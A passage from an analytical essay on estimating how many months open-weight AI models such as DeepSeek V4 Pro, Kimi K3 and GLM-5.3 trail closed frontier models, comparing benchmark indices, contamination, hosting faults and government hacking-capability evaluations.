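| 156.64 to 157.73 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | 46 days |
| 157.74 to 159.28 | None yet | 0 days |

With a score at the bottom of the interval, K2.6 would have been more than eight months behind. With one at the top, it would have been the best model in the world for three days, until OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Most scores in between are plausible to some degree, so "153 days" is far less precise than it looks. A score 1.6 points lower would have added 103 days to the lag, while a score 1.6 points higher would have left it unchanged.

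GPT-5 Pro's small gain over GPT-5 also affects GLM-5.1's lag. If GLM-5.1 had scored 0.07 points more, it would have passed GPT-5 but not GPT-5 Pro, and its lag would have fallen from 243 days to 182. It would have needed 0.28 points more to reduce the lag to 140 days.

The table overstates the uncertainty somewhat, because errors in the scores are partly shared. The intervals for K2.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro all extend about 3 points below the published score and 8 points above it. This suggests that much of the variation between reruns moves recent models up or down together, which doesn't change their order. Epoch AI therefore compares models within the same rerun when deciding whether one has caught up. The Bayesian version fixes GPT-5 at 150, and the other intervals describe each model's position relative to the fixed points.

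Averaging over five months also helps, because the frontier and the followers each pass several steps in that time and some of the lucky and unlucky placements cancel out. But by Epoch AI's scores, at most four models held the record among open-weight models from late January to late May, and three of them held it for all but a few weeks of the period. The 148-day average therefore depends on only a handful of scores.

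CAISI draws trend lines through the frontier models instead of following the steps from one record score to the next. On a sloping line, a small error in a score always produces a small error in months, whatever the trailing model's score. But this method assumes that progress is steady. A defender who wants to know when a particular model's abilities became widely available still needs the actual release dates.

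### What a single scale hides

Both formulas give each model a single ability score, so they predict that the more capable of two models will do better on every test, apart from noise. This is a good approximation if capability is roughly one-dimensional, meaning that models better at mathematics are also better at programming, science and so on by about the same amount.

Leading models don't fit this pattern exactly. Epoch AI also calculates separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, on the same scale as the general one. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra 166 points overall, before later updates raised its score, and Claude Fable 5.1 164. Astra had 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 had 167. The general index correctly puts Astra ahead on the whole set of tests, but a programmer who relied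 on it would choose the model that scored lower on software engineering.

CAISI's version discards this kind of information by design. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI, explains that in a one-parameter model, the total number of correct answers contains all the information about ability. If two AI models each solve 60 of the same 100 equally weighted tasks, they get the same θ, even if one solved nearly all the mathematics and the other nearly all the programming. The chapter's caveats about using such models for AI include that ability may have several dimensions.

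A model that is closer to the frontier on some tasks than on others doesn't really have a single lag, so its measured lag depends on the mix of tests. Amazon's Ergo almost equals Fable 5.2 on the software benchmark DeepSWE but scores less than a third as much on Terminal-Bench Science. On 3 December, Raschka put Ergo 177 days behind on the general Progress Index, nearly twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. That figure may greatly overstate the lag for a company that only wants software written and understate it for a laboratory. Similarly, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag on hacking tests than Epoch AI had found for general capability.

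The choice of weights affects the result whenever models are stronger in some fields than in others. CAISI weights its five fields equally, so hacking counts for a fifth of the total. The ECI doesn't fix each field's share. Its fit gives more weight to more informative benchmarks, so a field with many of them can affect the general score more than a field with few. Neither choice is wrong, but a follower that is strong in mathematics and weak in hacking could have quite different lags on the two scales even if both testers measured every ability perfectly.

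Uneven performance across fields matters less when comparing models over long periods. In Lee's figures, the leading models' scores in a single field differ from their general scores by 2 to 4 points, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart. But open and closed models were only 8 points apart in early 2026. At the frontier's recent pace, 2 to 4 points equal about one to two months of progress.

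## How the choice of tests changes the estimate

In spring 2026, estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the closed frontier ranged from about two months to about eight, mainly because they were based on different tests. All of them concern the weights that DeepSeek published on 24 April. These were a preview, and the final version followed on 13 August, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro*.

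### One model, five estimates

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), compares V4 Pro with three American and two Chinese models on 22 benchmarks. V4 Pro scores highest on three, two in competitive programming and one in mathematics. It almost ties with Claude Opus 4.6 on several others, such as SWE-Bench Verified (80.6% against 80.8%). CAISI took these scores to mean that V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

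DeepSeek itself wrote that V4 Pro trailed the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months" on reasoning tests. On those tests, V4 Pro beat GPT-5.2 (4.4 months old) and Gemini 3 Pro (5.2 months old) but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 (1.6 months old) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (2.1 months old). A strict backward-looking lag would count from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gives 2.1 months. DeepSeek seems to have counted from the models V4 Pro had already passed, so "two months" and "three to six months" may be two interpretations of much the same scores.

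The report also includes a private test of 30 coding tasks drawn from the work of DeepSeek's engineers. V4 Pro passed 67% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 47%, and Claude Opus 4.5 passed 70%, or 73% with extended reasoning. Opus 4.5 was five months old at the time, which suggests a lag of about five months. This estimate is rough because the difference between 67% and 70% is one task, and DeepSeek compared V4 Pro only with Anthropic's models on this test.

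The Intelligence Index gives a short lag. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026) reports a score of 52 points for V4 Pro, 8 fewer than GPT-5.5 and 2 fewer than Kimi K2.6. yaroslavvb used the index as it stood in June, when V4 Pro ranked above K2.6, and found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had reached V4 Pro's level 2.2 months earlier. This was the shortest lag of any open-weight model on that list.

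CAISI's estimate of eight months comes from its own tests, on which V4 Pro did about as well as GPT-5.

| Basis of the estimate | Closed models of similar ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's published scores, as CAISI read them | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
| Intelligence Index in June 2026 (yaroslavvb) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| DeepSeek's own statement about reasoning tests | Better than GPT-5.2, slightly worse than GPT-5.4 | 3 to 6 months |
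| DeepSeek's private coding tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 months |
| CAISI's tests | GPT-5 | about 8 months |

Commentators, none of whom had run new tests, leaned towards the longer figures. Two fellows of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, put the US lead at about seven months in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). One of them considered DeepSeek's statement broadly consistent with this, although seven months is just outside DeepSeek's range. *DeepSeek V4*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, said the lag felt longer than three to six months.

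The choice of index mattered just as much for Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced in July. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier*, scaling01 (2026) estimated that K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Intelligence Index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. According to that analysis, tests of agents and short coding problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index, and K3 is strong at both. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI's private mathematics benchmark, K3 trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. The ECI score was preliminary, because scaling01 calculated it from the few results available the day after the launch, some of them Moonshot AI's own.

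### Where the eight months come from

CAISI published V4 Pro's scores on nine benchmarks. All figures below are percentages of tasks solved.

| Test | Field | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 32 | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| PortBench | Software | 44 | 41 | 60 | 78 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 74 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 46 | – | 63 | 79 |
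| FrontierScience | Science | 74 | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97 | 90 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 93 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96 | 92 | 94 | 99 |

On GPQA and the three mathematics contests, V4 Pro is within six points of GPT-5.5. It is 33 to 39 points behind on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond. In PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, a model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. For ARC-AGI-2, CAISI used a set of puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation has not published, though some outside companies may have seen them. CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 difficult hacking challenges from a platform run by Arizona State University. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of these and estimated the rest of its score.

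The near parity in mathematics is partly a ceiling effect. On SMT 2025, GPT-5.5 misses 1% of questions and V4 Pro misses 4%, so GPT-5.5's odds of success are about four times as high, compared with 4.5 times on PortBench. But the SMT ratio depends on very few missed questions, so the true ratio could be quite different. Scores are well below 100% on Apex, a harder mathematics test in *DeepSeek-V4*, where V4 Pro scores 38%, GPT-5.4 54% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 61%.

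V4 Pro beats Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three mathematics contests, but scores 14 to 17 points lower on hacking, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. The ceiling can't explain this, because V4 Pro leads even on Apex, where both models score far below the maximum (38% to 35%). V4 Pro is strong in mathematics for its general level, so a test suite with more mathematics makes the estimated lag shorter.

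CAISI's equal weighting of fields, by contrast, widens the gap, because it gives the single tests of hacking and abstract reasoning more weight than each of the three mathematics tests. V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 5 percentage points in a plain average of the nine tests, and by 8 when scores are averaged within each field first. CAISI's estimate uses the same weights but comes from item response theory rather than averages.

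### Public and private tests in a wider sample

V4 Pro did worst on tests that DeepSeek had not reported, and two of these were at least partly secret. A May 2026 study looked for the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, mostly using scores collected by Epoch AI. The study's researchers run WeirdML, one of the private benchmarks.

For most benchmarks, thresholds were set at every five percentage points. The lag at each threshold is the time between the first closed model reaching it and the first open-weight model reaching it. Each lag is dated by the release of the open-weight model, so thresholds that no open-weight model has reached yet don't bias the trend.

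This works only if the benchmark's owner tested all the important models, which is rare. The researchers therefore reviewed each crossing and rejected it if an untested model had probably reached the threshold before one of the two models in the data and would have changed the lag significantly. When the same pair of models appeared at several thresholds of one benchmark, they counted the pair once. Claude Opus 4.7 made the initial judgements, and the researchers overruled some of them, always to include a crossing it had rejected. This left about 110 crossings, and the researchers drew separate smoothed trends through the private and public ones.

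As of May 2026, open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. The two trends had similar shapes over time, which the researchers took as a sign, though not proof, that both reflect something real.

These figures measure how long each threshold stood, which can be longer than the lag of the model that passed it. For example, the researchers discussed what would happen if V4 Pro received an official ARC-AGI-2 score of 40%. It would end waits of about five months at the higher thresholds and eight or nine months at the lower ones, all on the same day. So the study's 8 to 10 months isn't directly comparable to a release-day lag such as yaroslavvb's 2.2 months. The difference between private and public tests is more reliable because the researchers measured both the same way.

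A single independent tester clearly ran every model in a comparable way on only six of the 17 benchmarks. Three of these are public (GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5 and a mock version of the AIME mathematics contest) and three are private (WeirdML, SimpleBench and METR's time horizons). Most scores on older public tests such as MMLU and GSM8K come from the developers, who choose their own settings. The newest open-weight models had few results on private tests. V4 Pro, for example, had no official ARC-AGI-2 score.

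The private benchmarks also test different things from the public ones. Reasoning had by far the largest lag of any subject, but all three reasoning benchmarks were private. It is impossible to tell from this comparison whether open-weight models do badly on them because the questions are secret or because they test reasoning.

### Memorised answers or practised skills

The simplest explanation for a shorter lag on public tests is contamination, meaning that the training data included the test questions. Contamination shouldn't help on new questions of the same kind. *DeepSeek-V4* reports results on such questions from the February 2026 round of HMMT, a student mathematics contest held less than three months before V4 Pro came out. V4 Pro scored 95.2%, against 96.2% for Opus 4.6, 97.7% for GPT-5.4 and 94.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek had little time to train on these questions, so memorised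 answers probably don't account for V4 Pro's results in mathematics.

The results on software tests are less clear. From the public SWE-Bench Verified to the private PortBench, V4 Pro's score falls by 30 points, Opus 4.6's by 19 and GPT-5.5's by only 3. But the score of GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model from OpenAI, falls by 32. V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini are within three points of each other on six of the eight tests that both took, and V4 Pro is ahead on the other two, both in mathematics. If contamination in DeepSeek's training data had inflated V4 Pro's public scores in particular, its score should have fallen further than GPT-5.4 mini's. Both models' public scores may be inflated to the same degree, or PortBench may just be a harder test that separates strong models from middling ones better than SWE-Bench does.

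CTF-Archive-Diamond is further evidence that test secrecy alone doesn't explain the large gaps. V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 39 points on these hacking challenges, the widest gap in the table, although the challenges come from a platform outside CAISI's control and CAISI lists only PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 as held-out tests.

A developer can also tune a model to known tests without using the actual questions, by generating thousands of similar problems and training on those. This does make the model better at that kind of problem. A good score on a new HMMT paper doesn't rule out such tuning, because the new paper has the same format and style as the old ones. In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark suspected that Moonshot AI had done this with Kimi K3, and called the practice "benchmaxxing". Clark co-founded Anthropic, a competitor of Moonshot AI, and he gave an impression without measurements. The list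 of tests that Moonshot AI chose for K3 fits his suspicion to some extent. According to scaling01, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agents, and none tested hacking, biology or chemistry. K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. The same pattern would appear if Moonshot AI had worked hardest on what its customers want.

Narrower training data could produce the same pattern without any focus on tests. The 17-benchmark study suggests that large closed developers have more varied data, more business customers and more feedback from real use, which would help their models cope with unfamiliar tasks. The evidence on V4 Pro is mixed. It scores 58% on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 76% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 46% for Opus 4.6 and 45% for GPT-5.4. A Chinese programming blogger, quoted by ChinaTalk, tried V4 on four software projects and found that it knew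 obscure areas well enough to locate unusual bugs, but that it dropped details in large projects and produced less polished designs than Claude Opus. Four projects are a small sample, but one would not expect narrow training data to cause these weaknesses.

### Faulty hosting and token limits

Anyone with the weights can offer an open-weight model as a service, and some hosts make mistakes that slightly lower its quality. These mistakes are hard to detect.

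A tester who sends secret tasks to a Chinese developer's own service reveals them to the developer. For private tests, METR, Epoch AI and the WeirdML team therefore use other hosts that promise not to keep the data, a precaution that public tests don't need. The list of models Epoch AI published with its May estimate includes Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 hosted by Fireworks, and GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2 Thinking hosted by Together.

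Nobody has measured how much this adds to the lag. In the winter of 2025–26 the frontier rose by about 1.15 ECI points a month, so a fault that lowered an open-weight model's score by two points would add nearly two months. If such faults were common, they would account for a large part of the four-month difference between private and public tests.

For V4 Pro, CAISI avoided the problem by running the weights on hardware it rented, with DeepSeek's recommended settings. It still found a lag of eight months and a wide gap on both held-out tests, so bad hosting can't be the whole explanation. Bad hosting may still be part of the explanation for the 17-benchmark study's results.

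Token limits are harder to rule out. DeepSeek measured 80.6% for V4 Pro on SWE-Bench Verified, using its own software and allowing up to 500 steps. CAISI used different software, capped the number of tokens, and got 74%. Opus 4.6 fell less, from 80.8% in DeepSeek's table to 79% in CAISI's, so the gap between the two models on the same public questions grew from 0.2 points to 5. CAISI says its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', and thinks the likely reasons are the instructions, the software and the token limit. V4 Pro writes a great deal before it answers. Artificial Analysis counted 190 million output tokens for it on the Intelligence Index, and ranked it among the models that used the most tokens in its tests. A cap probably lowers the score of such a model more than that of a concise one.

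### Errors that favour closed models

Some developers have more access to private tests than others. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath problems, and testing any closed model means sending the tasks to its developer's computers. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), *ARC-AGI-2*'s semi-private tasks "have been exposed to commercial APIs and thus carry some risk of leakage". If a closed model has been trained on some of the tasks, it crosses each threshold too early, and the lag looks longer than it is. Two versions of FrontierMath and two generations of ARC-AGI make up four of the study's eight private benchmarks.

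Luck adds a smaller error. The first model to cross a threshold tends to have scored a little above its true ability, an effect known as the winner's curse. Suppose five closed models and one open-weight model all have a true score of 48%, and each measurement has a standard error of two points. Each model has a 16% chance of scoring 50% or more, but the chance that at least one of the five closed models does so is 58%. Most benchmarks include more closed models than open-weight ones, so closed models get more of these lucky early crossings. The researchers noted this bias but did not correct for it.

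These errors, like the hosting faults, make the lag look longer on private tests, while contamination and tuning by followers make it look shorter on public ones. The true lag could be anywhere between the two results. But some closed models may also have trained on public questions, which would lengthen the measured lag on public tests, and followers can practise for private tests whose general format they know, which would shorten it on those.

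### The dispute over CAISI's methods

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, and its estimate favors American companies. The Hacker News commenter ollin thought DeepSeek had probably tuned V4 Pro for public benchmarks, but also suggested a less charitable reading, that the US government had found American models best on tests only it could run. Small faults in the software around an agent can change its score, so a tester who overlooks them more often for one side's models will bias the result. ollin would not be surprised if a Chinese government evaluation reached the opposite conclusion.

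CAISI has a clear interest in the result. When NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, announced an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek models, it quoted a promise that the Commerce Department would "ensure continued U.S. leadership in AI". Nobody outside CAISI can check PortBench. In May, CAISI said it would later describe the test in detail and give a fuller account of its statistical method.

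In its defense, CAISI fixed its set of benchmarks in advance, so it didn't pick tests after seeing the results. It also ran the weights itself, and its copy of DeepSeek's model scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond, against the 90.1% DeepSeek reported, which suggests that the copy was working properly.

Each answer covers only part of the objection. Fixing the tests in advance doesn't make them a fair sample, because an agency could choose tests it expected American models to do well on. One of CAISI's charts does select tests by result. It shows the benchmarks DeepSeek reported beside those in CAISI's suite on which V4 Pro lags, though the eight-month estimate uses the whole suite. A model answers each GPQA question in one go, so matching DeepSeek's score there is little evidence about the agent tests, where software and token limits matter and where V4 Pro did badly.

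Evidence from outside CAISI is more reassuring. The independent foundation that owns ARC-AGI-2 gives Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 official scores about six points higher than CAISI's, so CAISI did not inflate the American models' scores on that test. The 17-benchmark study, which had no government backing, found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests. UK AISI placed V4 Pro between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 on short hacking tasks. DeepSeek had a strong incentive to present its model well, but V4 Pro still scored slightly below a five-month-old model on the company's private coding tasks. CAISI's estimate of eight months is at the long end of this evidence, but I don't see it as an outlier that only bad faith could explain.

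The cost comparison is easier to criticise. CAISI looked for an American model that was not much worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks and not much more expensive per token, and only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more, so its price looks unremarkable. But DeepSeek presents V4 Pro as a rival to much larger models. Running the whole Intelligence Index cost Artificial Analysis $1,071 with V4 Pro and $4,811 with Claude Opus 4.7. The fair comparison depends on which estimate of the lag is right. GPT-5.4 mini is the natural reference if CAISI's tests are the better guide, but it is too weak if V4 Pro is as good as Opus 4.6.

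### How to tell training to the test from ability

Comparing a public benchmark with a different, private one can't separate these explanations, because the two differ in subject and difficulty as well as secrecy. A cleaner experiment would have the same people write one large set of questions, divide it at random and publish only half. Any model might do somewhat better on the published half after a year of training on public text. The informative figure is the difference between two drops:

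excess drop = (public − hidden score of the follower) − (public − hidden score of a closed model)

If the excess drop is close to zero, contamination does not explain why followers look closer on public tests. If V4 Pro lost ten points on the hidden half and a closed model with the same public score lost two, eight points of V4 Pro's public score would come from exposure to the test.

This would catch memorised questions but not practice on similar ones, because the hidden half has the same format. To detect tuning, testers would need to wait until both models were out, then write new kinds of task that require the same skill. A follower that keeps its place on fresh contest problems but loses it on, say, unfamiliar mathematical work has been tuned for contests, whereas one that trails by the same margin everywhere is less able. Testers would also need to run both models with the same software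 and token budget, on hosts they had checked against the developer's own service. Otherwise the errors described earlier would affect the result.

### Why the lag on real work may be longer

Private benchmarks, like public ones, mostly consist of self-contained tasks that a program can mark. Developers train on large numbers of similar tasks because automatic marking makes them useful for training. The 17-benchmark study therefore speculates that followers are further behind on real work than even the private tests indicate. scaling01 agrees that most benchmarks don't represent real work, and adds that testers rarely put in the effort needed to get the best out of a model.

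Similarly, Nathan Lambert finds closed models "more robust and generally useful" than open ones with comparable scores, as quoted in 4o4-ai's summary of his mid-2026 predictions.

Some of V4 Pro's weaknesses would matter more at work than on a test. On a knowledge test by Artificial Analysis, when V4 Pro did not know an answer, it gave one anyway 94% of the time, so someone relying on it would have to check everything. In a survey of 85 DeepSeek employees who used V4 Pro for programming, 52% were ready to make it their main coding model and another 39% leaned that way. But they also reported that it made trivial mistakes and misread instructions when a request was vague, which benchmark questions seldom are.

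Results from direct tests of office work are mixed. On the tax tasks in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, V4 Pro scored 6.9%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is two months older, scored 10.3%. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from August, scored 21.4% on the same tasks, close to GPT-6.1 Sol's 22%. DeepSeek had people compare V4 Pro with Opus 4.6 on 30 professional tasks in Chinese, without telling them which model had written which answer. V4 Pro won or tied on 63% of the tasks, but DeepSeek chose them, and they suit its main market. A Chinese law firm might find no lag even if an American software company finds one of eight months.

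## Lags in hacking, long tasks and other specific abilities

A general lag averages over skills that followers pick up at different speeds, so it can be badly wrong for any one skill. The best evidence of this comes from hacking, because government institutes in Britain, the United States and Japan have all tested open-weight models on it. Even for a single model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, their published lags range from four months to almost seven.

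### Short exercises and a simulated network attack

In July 2026, UK AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail in hacking. Part of the test was a set of 70 short exercises, each on a particular skill such as cryptography or finding flaws in software. UK AISI left out another 26 exercises so that it could compare the results with older ones. It grades the exercises by the experience a person would need: 18 call for a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 for one to three years in the field, 19 for three to ten years, and 8 for more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each exercise.

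The rest of the evidence came from simulated attacks on computer networks. The main one, called The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. A model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps in order, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and its score is the average number of steps completed.

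| Open-weight model | Test | Closed models for comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Short exercises | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Network attack | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Short exercises | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Network attack | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | at least 7 months |

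UK AISI summarised this as a lag of 4 to 7 months. In internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, it had found a lag of 6 to 10 months. The newer range fits GLM-5.2 well but understates V4 Pro's lag. On the network attack, V4 Pro did not get as far as Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed models at hacking even when it came out.

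### Why the lag was longer on the network attack

A long chain of steps magnifies small differences between models, but this can't explain a longer lag in months. A model that succeeds at each step 98% of the time will complete 32 steps in a row in 52% of its runs, while a model that succeeds 95% of the time will do so in only 19%. This spreads the scores further apart without changing their order, and the lag depends only on the order. If GLM-5.2 were as good as Opus 4.6 at everything, it would get equally far into the network. So unless the result is chance, GLM-5.2 is weaker at something that the network attack requires and the short exercises mostly don't.

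GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. UK AISI suggests that GLM-5.2 may have lacked the hacking skill that the next step required, or may have been unable to plan and carry out such a long operation. The step counts can't show which explanation is right.

One missing skill can greatly lower a model's score on a test like this, because a model that can't do step 12 never gets to try steps 13 to 32. By contrast, a model that fails one short exercise loses only a seventieth of the score. But results on UK AISI's other simulated networks were broadly similar. This slightly favours the planning explanation, because otherwise GLM-5.2 would have to lack a crucial skill in each of them.

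UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than exercises. The difference between a four-month lag and a seven-month lag is also only one model version. GLM-5.2's lag grows by nearly three months if it matches Opus 4.5 instead of the next version, Opus 4.6.

The short-exercise result is more reliable. UK AISI repeated the test with all 96 exercises and 50 million tokens per exercise instead of 2.5 million, and the open-weight models still matched the same closed models. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so their true lag is probably a little shorter.

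The lag would be even shorter for an attacker on a fixed budget. On exercises that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per exercise and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the same comparison between Opus 4.5 and V4 Pro, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per exercise, about 45 times as much as V4 Pro at $0.28.

### The same model, six months behind overall and four in hacking

A separate American test, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), found that the model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, while its hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. This is the clearest evidence that a model's lag in hacking can differ from its overall lag, because both comparisons have the same tester, model and date. The overall score includes hacking, so without it GLM-5.2 would presumably have been more than six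 months behind.

Software engineering seems to account for much of the difference. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 42%, no better than DeepSeek's older V4 Pro at 44%, while Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On the hacking challenges of CTF-Archive-Diamond, GLM-5.2 scored 39%, compared with 32% for V4 Pro, and came within 7 points of Opus 4.6. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI accepted that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found it weaker than Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

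CAISI's other main hacking test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. A model writes an attack program for each flaw and is scored on how many of 16 milestones the program reaches. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, Claude Opus 4.8 38%, GPT-5.5 41% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57%.

Hacking itself involves several abilities. Mythos Preview scored 16 points higher than GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench but 5 points lower on CTF-Archive-Diamond. A follower that generally trailed both models by the same amount could therefore look much closer to the frontier on one test than on the other.

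CAISI switched off the closed models' external safeguards for its capability tests. That is the right way to compare what the models are able to do, but ordinary customers can't switch these safeguards off. GLM-5.2 was therefore less than four months behind what those customers can get a closed model to do, and may not have been behind at all.

### Kimi K3 and the hardest outcome

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week later, before the weights were public. It found that K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but well below the best closed models.

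| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network attack, average steps out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench, share of milestones | 24% | 32% | – |
| ExploitBench, flaws with the most serious outcome | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, in which an attacker can run any program on the target. K3 never achieved it, while the best closed models did for about half the flaws. The 32% in the row above does not reflect this gap, because K3 earned its points on the easier milestones. A security team worried mainly about full takeovers would have seen no sign in July that open-weight models were catching up.

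On the network attack, however, K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten runs. Its other nine runs must have averaged about 15 steps. The two most reliable closed models completed the attack in six and seven of ten runs. Three months before K3, GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of UK AISI's simulated attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in two of ten runs.

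Ten runs are too few to conclude that K3 was about three months behind GPT-5.5. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so K3 could be worse than GPT-5.5, equal to it or better. The average number of steps is more informative because every run contributes to it.

The two institutes did not publish a lag for K3 in months, but their figures allow a rough estimate. On ExploitBench, K3 scored below GPT-5.5 and above GLM-5.2, which was about as good as Opus 4.6. On 27 July, the date Moonshot AI had planned for releasing K3's weights, GPT-5.5 was three months old and Opus 4.6 was nearly six, so K3's lag in hacking was probably between three and six months. The institutes warned that K3's overall hacking score was less certain than other models' because it came from ExploitBench alone. Raschka puts K3's general lag at release at 95 days. By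 that estimate, K3 was at least as far behind in hacking as in general, whereas CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was less far behind in hacking.

### GLM-5.3 and the jump of spring 2026

UK AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 repeated much of that jump in August.

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. It called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and estimated that it trailed the leading American systems by about four months, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

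Anthropic's researchers reached a similar view in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). They describe Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish without human help, and GLM-5.3 as having strong abilities of the same kind. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, but less than five months later anyone could download GLM-5.3. AsiaOne reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%. Anthropic sells closed models and gains if people see open-weight ones as dangerous, but it has no obvious reason to exaggerate how close a competitor has come to its own best product. CAISI's estimate also agrees with Anthropic's view.

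Japan's AI Safety Institute had more trouble measuring GLM-5.3, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). It ran ExploitBench with one attempt per flaw and reported scores out of 16. GLM-5.3 first scored 0.61, far below the older GLM-5.2's 2.80. According to the logs, GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing for scoring in 32 of the 41 tasks. After the institute changed three settings in its test software and ran both models again, GLM-5.3 scored 8.34 and GLM-5.2 scored 3.37.

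Anyone who saw only the first result would have concluded that Z.ai's new model was a step backwards and that the lag in hacking was still growing. The Japanese institute doesn't know which of the three settings made the difference. It also warns that failing to find an ability under one set of conditions doesn't prove that a model lacks it. This applies particularly to open-weight models, since their users can change the conditions freely.

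The table below converts the ExploitBench scores to percentages. CAISI's figure for GLM-5.3 is the one the Japanese institute quotes. CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task.

| Model | CAISI | UK AISI and CAISI | Japan's AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57 | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38 | – | 33 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21 | 24 | 21 |
| Kimi K3 | – | 32 | – |
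| GLM-5.3 | 61 | – | 52 |

Testers' scores for GLM-5.2 agree fairly well, so GLM-5.3's rise to between 52% and 61% is far too large to be noise. It is less clear whether GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview on this benchmark, because three attempts give a higher score than one. In the Japanese test, GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution for seven flaws, while K3, released about a month earlier, failed on all 41. GLM-5.3's lead over Opus 4.8 in that test may be overstated, because only the two GLM models were retested with the new settings.

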